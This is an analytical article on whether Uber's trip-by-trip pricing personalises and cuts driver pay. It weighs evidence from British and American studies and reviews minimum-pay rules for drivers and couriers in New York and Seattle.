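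In Kala's model, too, the platform makes an opening offer that sorts drivers, then a revised one based on what they revealed. The less selective drivers gain by imitating the choosier ones, and average earnings are lower when drivers think only about the offer in front of them. Kala also cites a 1988 result by the economists Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole that a party unable to commit itself in advance comes closer to not discriminating at all as the number of dealings grows. In the example, this happens because a less selective driver with two later trips to protect gains $3.60 + $3.24 = $6.84 by holding out. The platform would have to offer $16.84 to make these drivers reveal themselves, but the choosier drivers would accept that too, so the platform could not tell the two groups apart.

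Factory workers who held back output for fear of a rate cut made much the same calculation. A believable guarantee helped their employers, and it would help a platform too. When 70 of the 100 drivers would accept $10, the platform earns $1,400 over two days if those drivers trust it enough to take $10 both times, but only $1,328 if it must first offer $13.60 to find out who they are. Uber says it ignores acceptance rates, and this would work as such a guarantee if drivers could verify it.

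Holding out is harder for a driver than for a factory worker. In the example every driver has a trip waiting, but on a real platform another driver usually takes a refused job a second later. Drivers and couriers have therefore tried to refuse together, as the Postmates couriers in Seattle did. If all the drivers who would accept less refuse offers below $14, the platform cannot tell them from the others, and nobody undercuts the group. But a courier who needs the money tonight has a reason to accept a lower offer.

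The limited evidence suggests that individual drivers achieve little by refusing low fares. San Francisco Public Press reported a survey by the campaign groups PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, which recruited 2,552 American Uber drivers through Facebook advertisements. Of those who had declined low fares, 73% said that Uber then offered them fewer rides or continued to offer only low fares. Because the figure combines these outcomes, it can't show whether Uber penalised drivers for refusing or the refusals made no difference. Uber called the sample unrepresentative and said it does not punish drivers for turning down trips.

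### The case against personalised pay

Dubal objects to companies using pay to steer drivers, as well as to low pay. On this account, they do so because they cannot easily give orders to people they treat as independent contractors. Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination therefore covers decisions about who gets which trip as well as the price of the trip, and would include the example of the $10 and $14 offers. Because the company sees how all drivers respond, it can work out what it takes to get the behaviour it wants, while drivers have to guess from their own offers.

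The article groups the harms to workers under unfair calculation, trickery and "gamblification". Dubal told NHPR that the most experienced driver, who works the longest hours, might be earning the least and have no way of knowing. In ordinary jobs, workers can usually see when seniority or skill explains unequal pay, and can argue about it. Dubal compares the work to roulette, saying an occasional good fare keeps people playing. In the drivers' survey, 78% agreed that driving for Uber felt like gambling.

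Dubal discusses the cameras that Amazon installed in the vans of the small firms that deliver its parcels. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, which cost them bonuses. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treated this as a software error. Dubal asks whether the deeper harm lies in using surveillance to decide what people earn, which would continue even if the cameras were fixed. For the same reason, Dubal doubts that disclosure is enough and proposes a ban that workers cannot sign away. Disclosure could tell a driver that a low reservation wage caused a low offer, but it would not raise the offer.

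Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, reached a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (2023). In Dubal's summary, the article identifies five forms of personalised wage. Some employers use close surveillance to reward output, some turn tasks into games, and some pay more to workers who adopt habits such as regular exercise. Others vary pay with demand, or experiment on workers to find out how much work they can get for a given wage. Dubal thinks two categories are enough, pay that depends only on productivity and pay that combines productivity with supply, demand and personal data to keep labour costs down. The longer list is useful because a rule against one practice could leave the others unregulated. A ban on using refusals to set pay, for instance, would not prevent random experiments.

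According to Kala, Teachout worries that personalised wages could worsen economic and racial inequality, and the proposed remedy is a ban on offering each worker exactly their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept. People who urgently need money tend to accept less, so a system that found each worker's reservation wage would pay them least. In the drivers' survey, 80% of drivers of colour drove overtime or relied on the income for essentials, compared with 68% of white drivers. If need lowers reservation wages, a formula that uses no data on race could still pay drivers of colour less.

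### The efficiency case

The argument in favour starts from price discrimination in shops. Kala cites the economist Hal Varian's proof that charging each customer the most they will pay is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The seller, however, takes the whole gain. Similarly, a platform that knows the lowest pay each driver will accept can hire choosy drivers whom a single low rate would exclude. With more drivers on the road, passengers wait less and may pay less, and drivers spend less time between trips. Kala therefore opposes a blanket ban, although the study finds that existing drivers lose. It suggests taxing platforms' profits and sharing the proceeds among workers, or making it easier for competitors to enter the market.

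This efficiency defence applies to the platform where 70 drivers would accept $10, but not to the one where only 50 would, because every trip there was already taking place. It also leaves out who gains, since a driver whose pay drops from $14 to $10 isn't compensated when another driver's passenger waits less. Evidence about who entered, who left and what happened to waiting times is needed to tell whether real markets look more like the first case or the second.

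Uber's arguments mostly support dynamic pay. In its American transparency report, Uber cites a 2024 paper by Juan Camilo Castillo, Dan Knoepfle and Glen Weyl, one of whom works at the company, on the long pick-ups that surge is meant to prevent. In the "wild goose chase" they describe, drivers who earn less log off, which makes the shortage worse. Higher prices would break this cycle just as well if every driver in the same place received the same offer, so the paper gives no reason to base pay on a driver's history.

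Competition could limit the damage without a ban. Uber points out that its contracts let drivers run several apps at once and take the best offer. If a rival pays $13 for a similar trip, a driver who would otherwise have accepted $10 will now refuse anything below about $13, so the platform can no longer pay less. This works only if the rival has a passenger nearby at that moment and the driver has time to compare offers.

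## What the evidence from 2023 to 2026 shows about pay cuts and personalised pay

Drivers' own records from before and after the switch to trip-by-trip pricing can show whether pay fell. Personalised pay is harder to detect, because someone has to compare the offers that different drivers received for the same trip, and platforms do not publish them.

### British drivers' records

Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people request the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange made these requests to Uber for its members, and each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files. Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, combined the replies for 258 drivers into a record of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The data came from Uber's own systems, so the researchers did not have to rely on screenshots or drivers' memories.

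After inflation, the average driver earned £22.20 per logged-in hour in the year before dynamic pricing and £19.06 in the year after, a fall of 14%. Pay per engaged hour fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91.

These figures imply that longer waits explain roughly four fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour. Drivers had a job for 60% of their logged-in time before the change (£22.20 divided by £37.01) and 53% the following year. If the share had stayed at 60%, they would have earned about £21.54 per logged-in hour.

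Waiting time depends on the number of drivers on the road as well as the pricing formula. Drivers who helped to design the study blamed Uber's recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. If those people would have joined anyway, hourly pay would probably have dropped under the rate card too. Binns and colleagues could not separate the two causes because the whole UK had the new system by the summer of 2023, leaving no British drivers on the old one for comparison.

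The researchers also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, or 8%. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which makes sense if the two figures are not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by roughly 9% between the two years, so the real fall would be about 15%.

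The winners and losers had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in hours worked or years of experience.

The sample is small compared with Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and somewhat younger than private-hire drivers in general. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange's international arm has filed a lawsuit in Amsterdam, alleging that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. At the £3.14 an hour that Binns and colleagues measured, a driver would have to be logged in for about 32 hours a week all year to lose that much. The sum is therefore plausible for someone who drives nearly full time, but the two figures are not independent, because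 Worker Info Exchange also supplied the data for the Oxford study.

### How much of the fare Uber keeps

In the Oxford data, Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25% after the fixed 25% commission ended, which supports its statement that its share has been stable, but the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare.

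Uber's average take rate per trip can stay the same while its share of total fares rises. Suppose two trips each take 20 minutes. One passenger pays £12 and Uber gives all of it to the driver, while the other pays £20 and Uber keeps half. The average take rate is 25%, the same as the old commission. But Uber keeps £10 of the £32, or 31%, instead of the £8 it would have kept under the old commission. The driver also earns less from the more expensive trip. Binns and colleagues found that, across the trips they studied, Uber's percentage rose and drivers earned less per minute as passengers' fares per minute rose.

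The researchers estimate that Uber's revenue from each hour of a driver's trips, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. That figure probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was 20% for the first year of it. Prices also rose considerably before the later period, so if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, it accounts for much of the increase. The researchers had no usable fare data for the year in between, because the field for the passenger's fare stopped recording it in February 2022.

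In the United States, the best-known figures come from Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School. His first study was *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine* (Columbia Business School, *Uber's Upfront Pricing System*, 2025). According to Newser's *Uber's Algorithm Shift Great for Uber, Not Drivers or Riders*, the study used tens of thousands of trips and more than 2 million trip requests, and concluded that upfront pricing had raised passengers' fares and cut drivers' pay.

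Sherman's second study, from June 2026, covers about 50,000 trips by three long-serving drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, reports that these drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and roughly 60 cents after a pay cut in 2019. After Uber introduced upfront pricing, their pay stagnated while fares kept rising, and by 2026 Uber was taking more than half. Much of the decline in the drivers' share therefore came before upfront pricing. Three drivers cannot represent a country, but their trips show how individual drivers' shares changed over nine years.

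Uber disputes these numbers. According to The Rideshare Guy, Uber replied that it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. The figures differ partly because Uber subtracts insurance and other costs before it calculates its share. Sherman examined those costs on 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made along the same 60-mile route. Uber's reported insurance and operating expenses ranged from $13.75 to $50.00 a trip. Day, time and type of service did not explain the differences, but the expenses were higher when the passenger paid more or the driver received less.

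Suppose a passenger pays $100 for this journey and the driver gets $45. Uber's take rate is about 41% if it reports expenses of $13.75, but 5% if it reports $50, even though the fare and the driver's pay are the same. Sellers concludes that the software is "pricing workers" and not risk. The test can't support that, because every trip had the same driver, but it gives outsiders good reason to doubt a take rate that depends on expenses only Uber can check.

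Larger collections of American records fall between the two positions. In the trips that Kala studied, Uber's service fee averaged 23% of the fare, drivers received 64%, and other charges made up the remaining 13%. Uber's share is therefore less than a quarter if only the service fee is counted, but more than a third if it includes everything the driver does not receive.

Uber's share can also rise without any cut in pay. Seattle guarantees drivers minimum rates, yet *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report based on tax data from 1.4 million trips, reports that the average amount Uber took per trip rose steeply between 2019, when it was $4.69, and 2024. Passengers paid for at least part of that increase.

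National figures for 2026 show a similar combination. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* puts drivers' average gross pay at a record $15.78 a trip, above its previous peak in 2021. Gridwise, which sells data on the industry, also reports that Uber's fees per trip rose 14% in a year and the median Uber fare rose 10.3%. After five years of inflation, drivers may still earn less per trip in real terms than they did in 2021, and the average may partly reflect the growing share of premium trips. But the figure still counts against the claim that American drivers now earn less per trip.

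### A comparison between American states

Unlike the British and Columbia studies, Kala's study includes a group of drivers whose pay system did not change. It uses 1.91 million trips by 647 drivers in 46 states between January 2021 and June 2025. The data came from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group that collects records from volunteer drivers. The Observatory's method resembles that of FairFare, which Binns and colleagues describe as a project that pools drivers' data to estimate Uber's take rate.

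Six states switched to upfront pricing in March 2022 and 25 more in September. The other 15 kept the rate card. Kala compares the change in pay in the states that switched with the change over the same period in the states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. If pay rose from $14 to $14.50 in the first group and from $14 to $15.50 in the second, the estimated effect of the switch would be a loss of $1, even though pay rose in both groups. The calculation also adjusts for each trip's distance, duration, place and time, and for lasting differences between drivers.

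Kala marks the latest draft, from April 2026, as preliminary, and its estimates of the pay cut vary. The introduction gives $1 a trip and the conclusion gives $2.41, which matches none of the main results. A method designed for changes that reach different places at different times gives $0.69. Kala's main model gives $0.76 or $1.27, depending on whether it accounts for how often drivers reject offers.

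The $1.27 is not an average, although the draft presents it as one. That version of the model has the form

change in pay = −$1.27 + ($1.08 × rejection rate),

so $1.27 is the loss for a driver who never rejects an offer. The average driver in the sample rejects 26%, which gives a loss of 99 cents and explains the $1 in the introduction.

The table compares the main estimates with their standard errors, which measure how far an estimate might be off by chance. By convention, an estimate counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

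| Effect of the switch | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per trip, all drivers | −$0.76 | $0.63 | 1.2 |
| Pay per trip, driver who rejects nothing | −$1.27 | $0.68 | 1.9 |
| Passenger's fare | −$2.60 | $1.19 | 2.2 |
| Wait between trips, driver who rejects nothing | −1.61 minutes | 0.72 minutes | 2.2 |

The evidence for lower fares and shorter waits is therefore firmer than the evidence for lower pay, though lower pay has received more attention. Fares fell by more than pay did, so the gap between them narrowed by $1.84 a trip relative to the states that kept the rate card. On these figures, the new way of paying drivers did not cause the rise in Uber's share that Sherman recorded. Uber could already widen the gap under the rate card, because passengers' prices were set separately from drivers' pay.

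Shorter waits offset at least part of the pay cut. The average trip in the data took 16.22 minutes and paid $16.22 before surge, bonuses and tips, and the driver then spent 17.41 minutes getting to the next passenger. That is about $28.90 an hour. If pay falls by $1 per trip and the time between trips falls by 1.6 minutes, the driver earns about $28.50 an hour, or 1.5% less. With the same reduction in waiting, hourly pay rises slightly to about $29.10 if the cut is $0.69, as Kala estimates, and falls to $25.90 if it is $2.41. Drivers also spend more on fuel when they make more trips per hour.

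This is a rough calculation from averages, and one of Kala's charts suggests a larger loss. In it, earnings in the switching states fell at first and then levelled off, while earnings elsewhere kept rising. The draft describes the chart as showing hourly earnings in one passage and earnings per trip in another.

Kala's dates are also uncertain because they come from drivers' accounts of when the new system reached their state. The Markup reported that Uber had already introduced it in 24 cities by early 2022. If some of the trips that Kala counted as "before" already had upfront prices, the estimates are probably too small. The sample is another weakness, because three quarters of all trips began in five states, and in one comparison only about 289,000 of 1.4 million trips came from the states that switched.

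Kala supports the efficiency case for personalised pay by reporting that drivers who entered the dataset after the switch rejected more offers, which would be expected if the new system had attracted choosier people. But drivers who are new to a volunteer dataset may not be new to Uber, and any driver might reject more offers once the app shows what each trip pays. The shorter waits are better evidence, although Binns and colleagues found that waits grew longer in Britain.

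### Phones side by side

The two brothers who compared their Uber offers in 2023 recorded the test for The Rideshare Guy's YouTube channel and could only guess why one of them did better, according to the public radio station WFDD (2023). In September 2024 the media organisation More Perfect Union published a video of a similar test with seven drivers in one room.

Besides errors of timing and location and random price tests, two drivers' phones could show different pay because one driver has a different type of car or qualifies for a bonus.

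Repeating the test would help to separate chance from a lasting difference. If the two phones showed different prices for five trips and chance alone decided which was higher, one particular brother would get the higher price every time in 1 of 32 such tests, and one or other of them would in 1 of 16. That is too likely for five trips to prove anything, especially since people are more inclined to publish a video when the result is striking. Over 20 trips, chance would almost never give the same brother the higher price every time.

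Even then, the test would only show that Uber treats the brothers differently, not why, because two people differ in many ways, such as their ratings, their time on the app and how often they refuse work. Dubal's theory is about what a platform does with this kind of information, so a convincing test has to vary one of these factors while keeping the rest the same.

### Do drivers who refuse less work earn less?

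If Kala is right that the algorithm learns from rejected offers, the switch should have cost willing drivers more than choosy ones.

The result points that way. For every 10 percentage points by which a driver's rejection rate is lower, the switch costs about 11 cents more per trip, or $14 a month at the average of 130 trips. But the estimate behind this, the $1.08 in the formula above, has a standard error of $0.59. If rejection made no difference, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time. The draft marks the estimate as significant at the 1% level in one table and at the 10% level in another, and only the 10% is right. Plausible values for the monthly effect range from a gain of $1 to a loss of $29.

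The measure of rejection also has a weakness, because the data contain only one rate for each driver, averaged over the driver's latest three months. For most drivers, those months came after the switch to upfront pricing, which may have changed how often they refused. Kala tries to correct for this by estimating what each driver's rate would have been without the switch. With this correction, the estimate becomes six times larger, at $6.63, but its standard error of $3.97 leaves it even further from the usual threshold for statistical significance. The draft wrongly says that the correction weakens the result, as one would expect from a less accurate measure.

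A separate calculation found that in the states that switched to upfront pricing, drivers who rejected 10 percentage points more offers earned 25 cents more per trip. This estimate is more than three times its standard error. In the states that kept the rate card, rejecting more offers made no detectable difference to earnings per trip. Upfront pricing therefore appears to reward drivers for rejecting offers.

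Personalised pay would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that some drivers are choosier than others. Under the rate card, similar trips paid the same, so drivers could not get a better rate by refusing one. Now that fares vary and drivers see them in advance, choosy drivers can raise their average pay by turning down the worst offers, even if Uber offers everyone the same prices.

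Suppose all drivers receive offers of $10, $12, $14 and $16 equally often for similar trips.

| Offers the driver accepts | Rejection rate | Average pay per trip |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0% | $13 |
| $12 and above | 25% | $14 |
| $14 and above | 50% | $15 |

Here, drivers whose rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher earn 40 cents more per trip, even though pay is not personalised. That difference is larger than either of Kala's estimates. Real drivers also refuse trips because of the destination or the drive to the pick-up, which would weaken the link between refusing trips and earning more per trip.

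The same explanation fits Kala's other evidence. After the switch, pay differences between drivers on comparable trips widened in the states with upfront pricing and not elsewhere. Kala attributes this to the software's new ability to learn about drivers and writes that nothing else changed. But the draft lists other changes that came with the new policy, including showing the fare on the offer screen and showing the same trip to several drivers at once. If drivers differ in how well they choose among visible fares, their earnings will spread out.

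Kala also finds that passengers pay more when a choosy driver takes the trip, and suggests Uber charges them extra to cover that driver's higher pay. But Uber says it sets the passenger's price before it knows which driver will accept. If so, the more likely explanation is that choosy drivers pick the trips with higher fares.

British drivers' refusals seem to have had a different effect. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more offers than those whose pay fell, the reverse of what the theory of reservation wages might suggest. The two results can both be true, because someone who accepts nearly everything may earn less per trip but wait less between trips. The researchers called the difference small and this part of their work exploratory. Some drivers at their workshop believed that Uber stopped sending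 them offers if they refused two jobs in a row, and said they accepted poor offers for that reason.

The evidence shows that pay for similar trips now varies between drivers, and that refusing some offers pays better per trip under the new system than under the old one. It hasn't shown that Uber offers a willing driver less for the same trip. In Kala's data, lasting differences between drivers account for only about 2% of the variation in pay per trip, while distance, time, place and other features of the trip explain most of the rest. These differences could still add up to a meaningful sum for a driver who consistently gets the lower price.

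### Favouring some drivers without changing the price

In *Driving the Drivers*, the economists Chen, Luo and Yuan report evidence of unequal pay through matching, as in the earlier example of the $10 and $14 trips. In transaction records from one leading ride-hailing company, they found that a driver's earnings at a given hour depended on when else that driver had worked. Someone who had been driving since four in the morning could earn more at seven than someone who had just started, because the software put the first driver ahead in the queue for trips.

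Drivers whose schedules the algorithm favoured earned 8% more per hour than the others. For a driver on $20 an hour, that is another $1.60, or $64 over a 40-hour week. All of them could in theory choose their own hours, but those who worked short or irregular shifts earned less per hour.

The researchers then used an economic model to estimate what would happen if the company had to treat every driver alike. Its revenue would fall by 12%, and drivers as a group would be better off. These simulated results depend on how well the model predicts drivers' choices. They suggest that a company might want to treat drivers differently because those who work long, steady hours are useful to it.

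Under this kind of favouritism, a driver who wanted to earn more should work longer shifts. The platform isn't estimating the lowest pay the driver will accept. If it were using refusals to do that, the driver should turn down more trips.

Nothing in the study shows that Uber ranks drivers by their hours. It concerns a different company, and platforms write their own software.

### Data that could detect personalised pay

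A complete record of offers, including those drivers declined, would overcome the main weakness in Kala's study. Completed trips show only the prices drivers accepted, so a low price that a choosy driver refused is missing from the data. In the example with four prices, a full record would show every driver receiving the same offers, averaging $13, and the apparent reward for refusing would disappear. If the choosy drivers had received better offers from the start, the record would show that instead.

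Each entry would need the trip, the time, the driver's position and vehicle type, the price, and the driver's current and earlier answers. Researchers could then check whether, among drivers who saw the same trip at the same moment, those with more past refusals received higher offers. The feature that shows one trip to several drivers at once would be especially useful because it creates such comparisons automatically.

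Without the company's cooperation, the next best option would be an organised experiment. Consumer Reports has run a similar test of passenger prices by having many people look up the same trip at the same time. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest group of prices was 42.4%. Some passengers had promotions, but many did not. The test did not measure drivers' pay, but it shows that outsiders can compare simultaneous offers on a large scale.

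Drivers could adapt the method by sitting together, running the app on similar cars and logging every offer that appears on more than one phone. They would need to swap places regularly so that a small location error on one phone is not mistaken for favouritism. If chance alone made the gap between two phones vary by about $1 from trip to trip, the random error in the average gap over 200 shared trips would be about 7 cents, so a consistent gap of 20 cents would be easy to distinguish from chance.

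To find out whether refusals cause the gap, the organisers would have to decide at random who refuses. For a month, half of the drivers could accept nearly every offer while the other half declined anything below an agreed rate. Both groups would then compare their offers for the same trips. Random assignment would spread other differences between drivers, such as experience and need for money, evenly across the groups. If the drivers who had refused more then received better offers, the software would be using their past answers, directly or through something closely related to them. Some participants would earn less that month, so somebody would have to compensate them.

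Neither the phones nor the experiment could fully detect the kind of favouritism that Chen, Luo and Yuan found, because a driver who is never shown a trip has no offer to compare. Detecting it requires records of which drivers were free nearby when each request came in and the order in which the software approached them. Only the platform has those records.

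## Pay floors, revenue shares and proposed bans on personalised pay, 2018 to 2026

Regulators can restrict how a platform's software sets pay without seeing the platform's records. New York City and Seattle set minimum pay for trips and deliveries, Lyft promises its American drivers a minimum share of fares, and some legal scholars want to ban personalised pay. Inspectors can check compliance with a pay floor or revenue share from the payments alone, but a ban is harder to enforce because someone has to show why a driver received a particular offer.

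### New York's formula for drivers

In December 2018 New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses the city's taxis and ride-hail cars, announced minimum driver pay for every Uber and Lyft trip. According to Fortune's *New York Makes Uber and Lyft Pay a $17.22 an Hour Minimum* (2018), the rule was meant to leave drivers with $17.22 an hour after expenses. Like the Oldham cotton list, the formula starts from a wage for the worker's time and turns it into a price for each piece. $17.22 an hour is 28.7 cents a minute. The Commission added a sum per mile for the car, fuel and insurance, about 63 cents judging from its later figures.

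Drivers who received these sums only for the minutes and miles with a passenger would earn far less than $17.22 an hour, because they also spend time waiting and driving to pick-ups. The formula therefore divides both sums by the utilisation rate, which is the share of all drivers' logged-in time that they spend carrying passengers. In an illustration by the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, drivers are logged in for 2 million hours and carry passengers for 1 million, so utilisation is 50%, and a trip that would otherwise pay $20 must pay $40. The original rate was 58%. For the example trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the 2019 minimum was

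((7.5 × $0.63) + (30 × $0.287)) ÷ 0.58 = about $23.

### Why the companies locked drivers out

Under the original rule, the Commission checked each January how busy Uber's and Lyft's drivers had been in the past year. If utilisation was at least 53%, it kept dividing by 58% in the pay formula. If utilisation was lower, it divided by the actual figure, which raised the minimum. On the 2024 rates, the minimum for the example trip was about $27.70. At 52% utilisation, it would have been about $30.90.

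The companies therefore had good reason to keep drivers busy. The economists who assessed the rule for the Commission in 2018 expected them to do so mainly by recruiting fewer drivers. The Commission found that Uber and Lyft instead kept recruiting, and that in 2019 and 2024 they stopped some drivers from logging in when there was too little work.

If 1,000 drivers are logged in and 500 have a passenger, utilisation is 50%. Locking out 60 of the waiting drivers raises it to 500 ÷ 940, or 53%, without any extra trips, and those 60 drivers lose the chance to earn. Some lockouts came in the middle of a shift. When drivers locked out by one company moved to the other's app, the second company had more idle drivers and a reason to lock drivers out too.

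The Commission changed the rules in 2025. It now divides the sum for time by 53.3% and the sum for distance by 68.5%, both measured over twelve months without lockouts. Drivers have a passenger for a larger share of their miles than of their minutes, probably because many park while they wait. The Commission no longer updates these percentages automatically, so a company cannot directly avoid a higher minimum by locking drivers out. A company must also give a driver 72 hours' notice before refusing access on a given day, and must allow 16 hours of access once a driver has logged in. Each breach carries a $500 fine. Exceptions apply to drivers who break the company's own rules, including rules against turning down too many trips.

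The current rates come from NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). Before the division, they work out at 87.9 cents a mile and 36.3 cents a minute, so the example trip must pay

(7.5 × $0.879 ÷ 0.685) + (30 × $0.363 ÷ 0.533) = $9.62 + $20.43 = $30.05.

Without the division it would be $17.48. The other $12.57 pays for average waiting time, the drive to the passenger and empty miles.

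The new method raised minimum pay for slower trips and cut it for faster ones. NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that in August 2025 the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the minimum per minute rose from 60.5 to 65.9 cents. The example trip gained 32 cents, but a 20-mile trip in the same half-hour lost $1.84. Trips faster than about 19 miles an hour lost pay. The Commission described the change as a 5% increase, but that was relative to the 2024 rates, and an inflation adjustment in March 2025 had already supplied most of it. In a comment on a later amendment, on the Commission's page *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment*, one driver called the 5% claim misleading because drivers on longer trips rely on the mileage rate.

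Fixing the divisor also has a drawback for drivers. At 53.3% utilisation, the time part of the formula gives them $21.78 for each logged-in hour. If Uber and Lyft recruited so many drivers that utilisation fell to 48%, this amount would drop to $19.61, and the trip minimum would not change until the Commission wrote a new rule. The old formula would have shifted some of that loss to the companies within about a year.

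Uber and Lyft could contest the floor in public, which drivers cannot do with Uber's own formula. They argued that the Commission had ignored the resale value of old cars, and it responded by cutting its estimate of running costs from 87.1 to 85 cents a mile. It rejected most of their other objections, including one about its reliance on a survey of drivers. The survey's response rate was only 4.8% after unusable answers were removed. The Commission pointed out that its estimates for fuel and insurance were close to those in a study Uber had paid for, although its estimate of the cost of buying a car was twice as high. In court, Lyft lost a challenge to the original formula, while Uber forced the Commission to explain a later increase more fully before it could take effect.

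### New York's couriers and their tips

New York began to enforce a separate pay floor for restaurant couriers in December 2023. Apps could pay about $18 an hour for all the time a courier was logged in, or an average of about $30 an hour for time spent on deliveries, according to News 12's *Delivery drivers say city's new wage rule makes it harder*. The two methods cost the same if couriers are busy 60% of the time. If they are busy only 40% of the time, the second method pays $12 per logged-in hour. From April 2024 the city let an app use the second method only in pay periods when its utilisation was at least 53%, plus two others a year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Rules Relating to Contracted Delivery Workers* (2025).

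Some apps limited couriers' hours because couriers' waiting time now cost them money. One courier told News 12 that he could no longer just log on and start work, and had to make a schedule.

When the floor took effect in New York, Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved tipping from checkout to a separate screen that customers had to find after ordering. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*, the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week. Tips averaged $2.17 on apps that still offered tipping at checkout, so the new design explains much of the drop, though those apps' customers may differ in other ways.

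The city then required apps to offer a tip of at least 10% before or during checkout. Uber and DoorDash sued, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and it took effect in January 2026. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reports that the average tip rose from $1.18 to $2.29 in the following four weeks. It has not returned to $3.66, partly because the apps sometimes suggest smaller tips in New York than elsewhere.

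The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection puts couriers' average earnings, including tips, at $10.48 an hour before the pay floor and $27.32 in July 2026. Deliveries rose from 2.6 million to 3.3 million a week. Every app must submit this data, so the figures don't depend on volunteers, but the Department enforces the law it is assessing and had no similar city without such a law for comparison. Deliveries might have grown faster without the floor. Hourly earnings also rise when an app shortens waits by letting fewer couriers log in at quiet times, so the figures don't show how many couriers earn more over a week. Shorter waits alone are still unlikely to explain an increase of $16.84 an hour, since the floor itself is now $22.13 before tips. The floor has covered grocery couriers since January 2026, according to the Department's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026).

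### Seattle's floor and the number of jobs

Seattle has required minimum pay for each delivery since 13 January 2024. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance* gives the 2026 rates as 47 cents a minute plus 80 cents a mile, with at least $5.34 for any job. A delivery of 20 minutes and 4 miles must pay at least $12.60. One of 6 minutes and 1 mile comes to $3.62 by the formula, so the $5.34 minimum applies. Tips and bonuses do not count towards the minimum.

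Seattle's minimum covers only engaged time. The city set the per-minute rate above its ordinary minimum wage to allow for waiting, but the rate stays the same however long couriers wait. Seattle also gives couriers a right to log in and protects them from penalties for refusing offers, so apps cannot reduce waiting the way Uber and Lyft did in New York.

An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied the law using records from August 2023 to July 2024 from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings. They compared 377 couriers who had worked mainly in and around Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in Washington state, all of whom had made more than about 20 deliveries a month. Base pay for a delivery in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52. The Seattle couriers also worked in nearby areas the law did not cover, so their average base pay per delivery rose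 by less.

| Seattle's busier couriers | Average before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tip per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries a month, for those still working | 106 | −26% |
| Monthly earnings after the first month | $1,072 | About zero |

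The last three rows are consistent with each other. A courier whose pay rises from $10.37 to $13.93 a delivery earns the same from 26% fewer deliveries. Couriers didn't appear to work fewer hours, though those estimates are imprecise. They waited about five minutes longer between jobs and drove further to the next one.

An and colleagues explain this by free entry. When each delivery pays more, more people sign up, and couriers wait longer between deliveries until the gain is gone. Within three months, people who had not been delivering before the law were doing most of Seattle's deliveries. Demand also fell, because DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats each added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders. In An and colleagues' model, a floor per task raises earnings only if the number of couriers is limited and customers are not too sensitive to price.

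Uber Eats and Instacart stopped Seattle customers from tipping at checkout, and An and colleagues say monthly earnings would have risen if tips had stayed the same. They cannot tell whether the apps made this change to soften the price increase for customers or to turn couriers against the law. If the aim was to turn couriers against the law, couriers could fare better in the long run than the study found. Their Gridwise data also cover only about one driver in ten, and busy drivers are more likely to use Gridwise.

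The city has since published figures from the five largest delivery companies, covering all 92,801 people who worked for them. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) shows completed jobs rising by 3.2%, from 197,148 a week in the first half of 2024 to 203,469 a year later. In a statement published with the figures (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2026), James Parrott, an economist who helped to design New York's driver formula, said they contradicted some press reports. The figures do not contradict An and colleagues, because both periods come after the law took effect. If the law cut the number of jobs in early 2024, the number could still be below its earlier level after a 3.2% rise, and the city's data do not include that earlier level.

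The same data partly support the free-entry explanation. The number of active courier accounts grew by 12.9%, four times as fast as the number of jobs, so the average account fell from 13.7 jobs a week to 12.6. But average weekly earnings per account, including tips, rose from $314.40 to $341.62, so new couriers had not yet cancelled out the second year's gains by the middle of 2025.

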